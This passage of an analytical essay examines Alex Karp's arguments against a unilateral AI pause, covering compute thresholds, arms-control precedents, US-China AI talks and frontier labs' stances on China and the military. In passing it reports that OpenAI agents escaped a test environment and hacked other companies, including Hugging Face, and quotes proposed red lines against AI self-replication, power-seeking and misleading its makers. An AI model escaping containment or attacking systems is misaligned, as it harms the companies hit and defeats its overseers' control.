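The middle column uses the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimated that running costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall, with quality-adjusted prices roughly halving in a year. It also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models do more computation per task. Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, and that the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

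So the 13-fold figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But every column of the table ends below 10,000 chips, and a fixed threshold fails in all of them within three years. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to watch many more companies and universities, and eventually sites that no satellite could find. They could also try to slow research that reduces the computing power needed for training, but that would be very hard to check because a researcher can have a useful idea without using any chips.

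*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem that would arise even if training methods never improved. In its example, China is six months behind when America stops. China needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress had come from ideas that spread from the leader. If both countries pause but keep installing chips, so that their compute doubles every six months, a country that cheats later in the pause will have more chips and catch up faster. After two years, China would need less than six months to catch up.

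America therefore has less time to notice and respond, and must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a joint pause of five years.

The exact months mean little, since Gan takes the main assumptions from the group's own scenario. But the reason for the decline is simple and probably right, and it suggests limiting the production of new chips as well as their use. The example also partly supports Karp. If China had as much compute as America, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An American advantage in chips would make an agreement easier to enforce, which is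 a reason to negotiate while America still has that advantage.

### Missiles and germs

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, neither would let the other's inspectors in. They relied on satellites instead, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. The Soviet Union broke a treaty on missile defences by building a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was working, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. The treaty held in the meantime because the radar was visible to satellites and slow to build.

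Inspections came later, with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says the closest precedent for an AI agreement is perhaps the START treaty of 1991, which had detailed rules for checking compliance. The treaty let either country leave with six months' notice. That is a short time to build missiles, but it is as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models.

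The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, went very differently. It banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

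The Soviet germ weapons program is the best historical evidence for Karp's view of adversaries. The United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union took advantage by continuing to build them. But Ken Alibek, former deputy head of Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the Soviet program, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their old sites in 1991. Inspections might have corrected that belief earlier, though it is hard to know whether Soviet leaders would have cared.

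Training a frontier model today is more like building missiles than making biological weapons, because it takes enormous sites and equipment from a handful of factories, and a secret project would need months to produce anything. A finished model is more like a biological weapon, because a spy can smuggle it out and anyone who has it can make copies. If the compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, training will become more like making biological weapons too.

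AI also shares with biology the problem that its facilities have civilian uses. Inspectors could simply count missiles, which have only one purpose, but they have to find out what goes on inside a data centre or a vaccine factory. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of civilian reactors and fuel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of AI chips to the agency's accounts of nuclear material, but notes that the agency can work only with the consent of the countries it inspects.

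Karp would be right to distrust a Chinese promise that nobody checks, or one about small-scale military software, which nobody could check. His argument is much weaker against a limit on very large training projects, as long as dangerous models still need sites that satellites can see. But the two countries haven't built most of the tools for enforcing even that limit, and it might not work for long.

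### Safety research that rivals could share

Governments could prepare for an agreement by developing the tools together, but research on AI safety can also help a rival. For instance, training with human feedback makes chatbots better behaved and also much more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether working together in each of four research areas would make AI more capable, help one country more than the other, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage.

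Some researchers think verification is one of the safest kinds of research to share. A method for confirming how much compute a company used teaches a rival very little about building a better model. The main danger is that one country might hide a flaw in the method and use it later to cheat. Publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws could reduce that risk.

Shared protocols also look fairly safe, because they mostly contain what both countries already know. For example, the two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting models from theft, without revealing their own companies' security methods.

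Joint testing of dangerous abilities is harder. Testers try to get a model's best performance, and the techniques they use may make it more capable in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and developers later built it into some products. A test of hacking skills may also reveal what a country knows about hacking. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk. If the countries shared computing facilities, a partner could also use them for harmful work.

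In Gan's model, safety research can also prolong a pause. If both countries do the same amount and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because each has more to gain from keeping it and less from breaking it.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear verification and safety during the Cold War. In 1988 their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their methods could verify compliance with a treaty limiting the size of tests. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States also shared the basic design of the locks that prevent an unauthorised person from setting off a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

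## What US-China talks on AI risk have produced

The United States and China have held official talks on AI risk under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The two countries have endorsed a few sentences about keeping humans in control and, in September 2026, agreed to set up a way to warn each other about serious accidents. Neither country has offered to develop AI more slowly.

| Meeting | Who met | What they agreed | In writing? | What followed |
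|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Officials from 28 countries | The most capable AI could do catastrophic harm | Joint declaration, not binding | Summits in Seoul and Paris |
| Geneva, May 2024 | American officials and Chinese diplomats | Nothing they announced | Separate accounts | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi Jinping | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement | No published rules |
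| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To start a dialogue on AI | Nothing concrete at the time | A first round in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists in almost the same words | Another round due in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans must take part in military decisions, by the American account | No | A summit in Miami due in December |

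### From Bletchley Park to Lima

The Bletchley Park summit, which Karp attended, produced the first document on the dangers of advanced AI that both the US and China endorsed. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The participating governments promised to study the risks together and meet again, but set no limits.

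China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement, which the United States endorsed. The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, did join 15 other developers there in promising to publish safety plans. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Vice-President Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

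Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI between their officials, who met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its best model, the day before the Geneva meeting. The two governments next held official talks on AI 28 months later. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies.

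Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, had a clearer result. The White House said that neither country would hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The exact wording was narrower. The leaders agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently (quoted in Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*).

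The promise covers the decision to fire, but not the information behind it. An AI system could still interpret the radar signals, tell a president that missiles were on the way and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might well follow its advice. The promise was also easy for both leaders to make, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Still, it ruled out a specific use of AI, which the Bletchley Declaration did not do.

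### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. But AsiaNews (2026) reported that the summit brought no concrete announcement on AI, and that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, promised talks about guard rails while stressing that America had to keep its lead. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina project, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

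The first round took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was also the first official AI dialogue of any kind under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted when the plan leaked in July.

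Trade negotiators ran the September talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Using the trade talks helps because the negotiators already meet often. But those talks also cover tariffs and chips, so either side can hold up one subject to get its way on another.

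Trump's public remarks that week gave little hint of an agreement. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

The next night, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. China published its own list of results on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

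The two governments' texts on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical and differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

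Matching written texts are an advance on Geneva, but they contain almost no detail. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

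The channel will also depend on companies, because a government can warn its rival only about accidents it knows of and will often have to learn of them from the lab responsible. Escaped agents could reach a computer in China in less than a second, but California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

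Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development.

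### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua mentioned no agreement on military AI and no reply from Trump on the subject. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

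Bessent gave a very different account on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement released after the talks that mentioned the agreement. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details.

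Bessent may still be right about what Trump and Xi said. Official accounts of such meetings leave a lot out, and Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with a more specific promise about weapons. But China can easily disown an agreement that only an American official has described. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

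Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. At one point in the interview he said a human must be involved in "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing its target. Elsewhere he said only that a human must be involved in launching a "major military operation", which would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Karp has supported human oversight of military AI since 2023, so he could accept either version in principle. But he would doubt that China would keep to it, and nobody has a good way to check the software in another country's drones.

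The technology rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Bessent said on CNBC that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

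It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks due in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What supporters of dialogue ask for

Most people who want the two countries to cooperate ask for much less than a pause. Some of the most detailed proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western scientists held since 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

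In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines for AI systems:

- They should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help.
- They should not take actions that unduly increase their own power.
- They should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- They should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious losses.
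- They should not be able to consistently mislead their makers about whether they could cross the other lines.

These would be real restrictions. Labs already use AI to help build its successors, so regulators would have to decide how much human approval is enough. A strict version of the first rule could slow the leading American labs most. But it would also cover Chinese labs, so Karp's objection to the US stopping alone doesn't apply.

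At a meeting in Venice that September, the scientists asked for international agreements on emergency preparedness, under which national safety authorities would register models, report incidents and plan for a disaster. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up two years later would provide a small part of this.

Scholars at the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks about AI and security since 2019. Brookings has recently held two discussions on what the official dialogue should do next. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered the first, in October. The second, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), was in November and also dealt with the emergency channel.

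Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could then enforce similar duties on its own companies. This would be easier to negotiate than a limit on computing power, though each government would still wonder how strictly the other was applying the rules.

Leaders of American labs have also made proposals. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei suggested starting with promises every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Roytburg wrote that Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

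Altman's remark is closer to the unilateral restraint that Karp attacks, but it concerns one company, which can speed up again at any time. Altman had also been promoting a deal between the US and Chinese governments. He told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they agreed on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

Britain wants to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

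The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Burnham's plan would cover two of the three adversaries Karp usually names. But Burnham has not asked anyone to stop training models. The compact would probably need Trump's support to have much effect on frontier AI, and Trump told the UN in September that he rejected international control.

### What Beijing proposes, and why it distrusts Washington

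The Chinese government has promoted its own plans for governing AI since October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative supports keeping AI under human control and testing it for risks. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. Its opposition to disrupting the supply of technology is an obvious reference to American export controls.

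In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that China presents the organization to poorer countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the organization, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

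Chinese officials often suspect that American concern about safety is really about staying ahead. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper good governance. Many people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

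Americans have given Chinese officials reasons for suspicion. On the same day, Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development and a block on sales of the most advanced chips to China. The two aims are consistent, but to a Chinese official they look like a proposal that both countries slow down while China also loses access to the chips. Karp's remarks about American dominance can only strengthen that impression.

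In November, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong.

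The party journal essay suggests that China's leaders don't see the danger only as an American invention, though it isn't government policy and doesn't commit China to slow down. They may be coming to fear AI while still distrusting American proposals for dealing with it, which would make an agreement possible but difficult.

China is also working on domestic rules. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The government had already put a general AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024, but left it out in 2025.

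Chinese developers must register public chatbots and assess their safety before release. American companies face no general federal requirement of this kind, so the common claim that regulation would let China win the AI race does not account for how much China regulates. But many of the Chinese tests check for politically forbidden answers. Before exchanging testing methods, the two governments would need to agree on which dangers to test for.

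### Moonshot's safety measure

One Chinese company has given up some capability without a treaty. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

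Moonshot's decision is weak evidence against Karp's claim that adversaries have no reservations about AI. Moonshot is a company, so its choice shows little about what China's armed forces are doing. The cut also offset only part of the model's large gain in hacking ability over its predecessor. Because anyone can download the model, a skilled group could train it further on the missing material.

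Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may also make it less useful to people defending their computers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to fight back, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that they used an open Chinese model instead.

### Why sceptics expect little

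The agreements so far are vague, which is a serious objection to relying on them. The two governments could endorse the Bletchley Declaration and make the promise about nuclear weapons because these required so little, and both countries carried on building more powerful AI. Such statements are useful if they lead to more specific ones, but two years after Lima the two countries had not published a definition of human control.

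China's record with crisis channels is also discouraging. It cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

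This is a particular problem for an AI channel because an accident is most dangerous when relations are already bad, such as during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when Chinese officials might stop answering. Regular drills and staff authorized to answer without asking their leaders first might help, but neither government has announced either measure.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows what a working channel can do. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israel mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship.

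Sceptics can also argue that Beijing will use talks about safety to win concessions on technology. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If Washington agreed to them in return for vague promises about AI safety, it would give up some of its advantage in computing power. That advantage would also make a later limit on AI easier to enforce. But talks don't force Washington to make that trade, and in November it tightened the controls without ending the talks.

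Even analysts who see a common interest expect slow progress. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Some analysts in the article thought modest steps could lead to closer cooperation later. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects "promising".

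### How far the two governments have got

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing were talking about AI risk, which is the easiest level of coordination and the only one they had clearly achieved. They had also agreed in writing to create an incident channel, but there was no public evidence that it was working.

Shared testing standards are still only a subject for discussion. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices, which is a first step, but each could do so without changing how it tests. A common test for one danger, such as whether an AI model would help someone make biological weapons, would be much stronger evidence of progress.

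Neither government has announced negotiations on verified limits on AI, and both have rejected even a slowdown, a smaller step than a joint pause. The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions concern how armed forces use AI and would not limit how powerful it becomes.

Karp's prediction that adversaries will not pause has held up so far, since China has agreed to nothing that would slow its AI development. The United States has not agreed to anything of the kind either, so a Chinese official could make the same prediction about Americans with equal confidence. Washington has never publicly offered Beijing a limit that both sides could check, so there is no direct evidence of whether China would accept one.

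## Whether American AI labs underrate the rivalry

Karp's last premise seems to be that the frontier labs whose models Palantir uses behave as if the United States had no enemies. He has never set out this charge in full, but it is easy to reconstruct. A lab that forbids some military uses of its model leaves American soldiers with worse tools, while an adversary's soldiers face no such limits. A lab that asks for a slowdown gives adversaries time to catch up, which is why Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to Amodei's September essay.

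The charge is strongest when it includes the government's authority over defence. An elected government answers to voters for the country's defence. It also has intelligence that companies don't, so a lab that overrules it on military matters is guessing about some of the threats.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had contracts with the Defense Department, and each company restricted how the department could use its models. Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that the department wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People* describes as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said he could not "in good conscience"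 accept the new clause.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make Anthropic build what the military wanted. The Pentagon also declared the company a threat to the American supply chain, a power the Miami Herald noted it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. OpenAI then signed a deal for classified work, which Altman said included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's. In March Anthropic won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, after arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars.

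This dispute is weaker evidence for Karp's charge than it first appears. Refusing to help the government watch Americans does not help China. The exception for autonomous weapons could matter in a war, but Karp told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted human oversight of military AI. He and Amodei differ mainly over who should set the limits. Karp wants the military to have "wide license" within the law, while Amodei wrote limits into a contract. Amodei has also asked for laws on the subject, which would leave the decision to Congress. In June, according to The Decoder, he called for accountability rules for autonomous weapons and a ban on using them domestically.

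Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, made the argument about authority more clearly than Karp. He wrote that even a seemingly innocuous ban on targeting civilians could give a company "massive control", because cultures disagree about such terms. He also cited President Truman's seizure of the railroads as a precedent. Truman also seized the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

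Anthropic let the armed forces use its technology, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the United States had no enemies. Its Claude models were part of Maven, the Palantir system that the Pentagon uses for targeting, and Gioino reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude's key role in preparing the strike on Iran.

By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If Sankar is right, Anthropic's refusal did American forces little lasting harm. But Gioino had warned in March that losing Claude could force Palantir into a costly overhaul, so Sankar has a reason to make the change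 sound easy. Karp's charge would be much more serious if every leading lab had refused.

### The nationalisation warning

At the a16z summit in March, Karp warned AI companies that the government would nationalise their technology if they took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. He expected a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree only that the industry isn't paying its way and that the state should take it over.

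Karp's warning was a prediction about American politics. People who had lost their jobs to AI could turn against the industry whether or not China was catching up, so the warning adds little to the charge that labs underrate foreign rivals. It may still be a good prediction. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to build a model was already a step toward what he predicted.

The warning also shows how Karp differs from people who think the race will decide everything. Aschenbrenner wanted a government-led project because he thought private labs could neither guard superintelligence nor be trusted with it. Karp presents government control as a punishment that companies should try to avoid. Sankar is more relaxed about partial government ownership. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked him in July about the government taking shares in companies critical to national security, which some people had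 suggested for frontier labs, he said he was glad to have the option "on the table", as *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Talks Defense Tech Adoption* (2026) records.

### What the labs say about China

Anthropic has pushed hard for tougher policies towards China. In December 2025, Chhabra told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025). He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to protect America's lead.

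In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and mostly need to avoid wasting the advantage they already have. According to The Decoder's summary of the paper, Chinese labs had far fewer chips but stayed close by smuggling some, renting others in foreign data centres, and training their models on the answers of American ones. In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries.

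In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Karp charged on CNBC in July that the labs would supply America's adversaries but not its military. That describes Anthropic poorly, because it had cut off those companies entirely and had refused the military only two uses.

OpenAI has used the rivalry in its lobbying. In March 2025 it told the White House that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was state-controlled. It also said that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying of protected work. National security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic appeared together in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* and described supplying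 the US government first, then close allies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argued that projects linked to the Communist Party might lose control of their AI, and if they didn't, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily (quoted in full in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Chinese officials objected (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

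Like Karp, Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause made little sense, but his reason was different. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

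Bauschard thinks Amodei overrates the rivalry. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without saying what China would lead in, by how much or for how long, and that a slightly better model doesn't design drones, find the minerals for them or build the factories. The same objection applies to Karp. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, whenever he turns to China, that AI might escape its makers' control. That seems unfair, since loss of control is the first danger in the passage Bauschard quotes.

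Amodei and Karp therefore agree that AI is dangerous, that America should stay ahead and that it should not stop alone. They disagree about how likely the labs are to lose control of what they are building, and about how much of its lead America should give up to prevent that. Karp's charge is wrong about Anthropic, at least, which is aware of the rivalry with China but judges the risk of AI differently than he does.

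### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Part of Karp's charge still holds, because Amodei's own numbers are hard to reconcile. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, but he also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of ability. Estimates of America's lead range from about three to nine months, all less than a year.

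Amodei's November essay turned the general idea into five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

- Labs would assess the risks of every frontier model from the time they begin training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
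- The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would work inside the labs, much as bank supervisors do.
- A "speed limit" would make labs wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- An agency would block models that became too capable for their safeguards, which Amodei now prefers to a cap on compute.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train a model. The government could stop a company from building a model at all, even when the danger was not immediate. Amodei wants other countries to adopt similar rules, but an American law could not stop a training run in China. If only democracies passed such laws, they would slow down alone.

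The speed limit shows how much this could shrink the lead. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has begun with 14 days. If a 90-day wait delayed research by the full 90 days, it would use up almost all of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the models they already had. But the wait would apply again to each much stronger model, so the delays would add up.

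Amodei can answer with Parrack's argument that America can safely slow down as long as it keeps its advantage in compute. This makes export controls essential to his plan, because without them America could slow down only briefly. But the controls also make it harder to get China to cooperate on safety, the other half of his plan, because they deny China chips.

OpenAI has tried some restraint. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence could outstrip people. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. That pause is close to the unilateral one Karp warns against, and American labs were still ahead in December. But it is a weak test of his warning because OpenAI's American competitors could continue training their models.

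### Complaints about prices and data

Many of Karp's attacks on the labs have nothing to do with adversaries. In July he spent 20 minutes criticising them on CNBC, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*. He said that chief executives told him privately that they were getting "no value" from the AI tools they bought, and that the labs charged too much. He also complained that companies had "irresponsibly" described their models as dangerous to everyone without explaining how they would protect customers' intellectual property.

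These are a competitor's complaints. They may be fair, but they don't concern competition with China. Karp also praised the labs in the same interview, calling Amodei a "historic figure" and saying he had never seen anything like Anthropic's success. That success would be hard to explain if so many customers were getting no value.

Karp's complaint about exaggerated danger is partly political. The White House had recently asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit or delay the release of their strongest models, and some developers blamed Amodei's warnings for this. If the warnings were false, they would have slowed America down without good reason. But Karp has repeatedly called AI dangerous himself, so he needs to explain which warnings go too far.

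### Sankar and the "doomsday cult"

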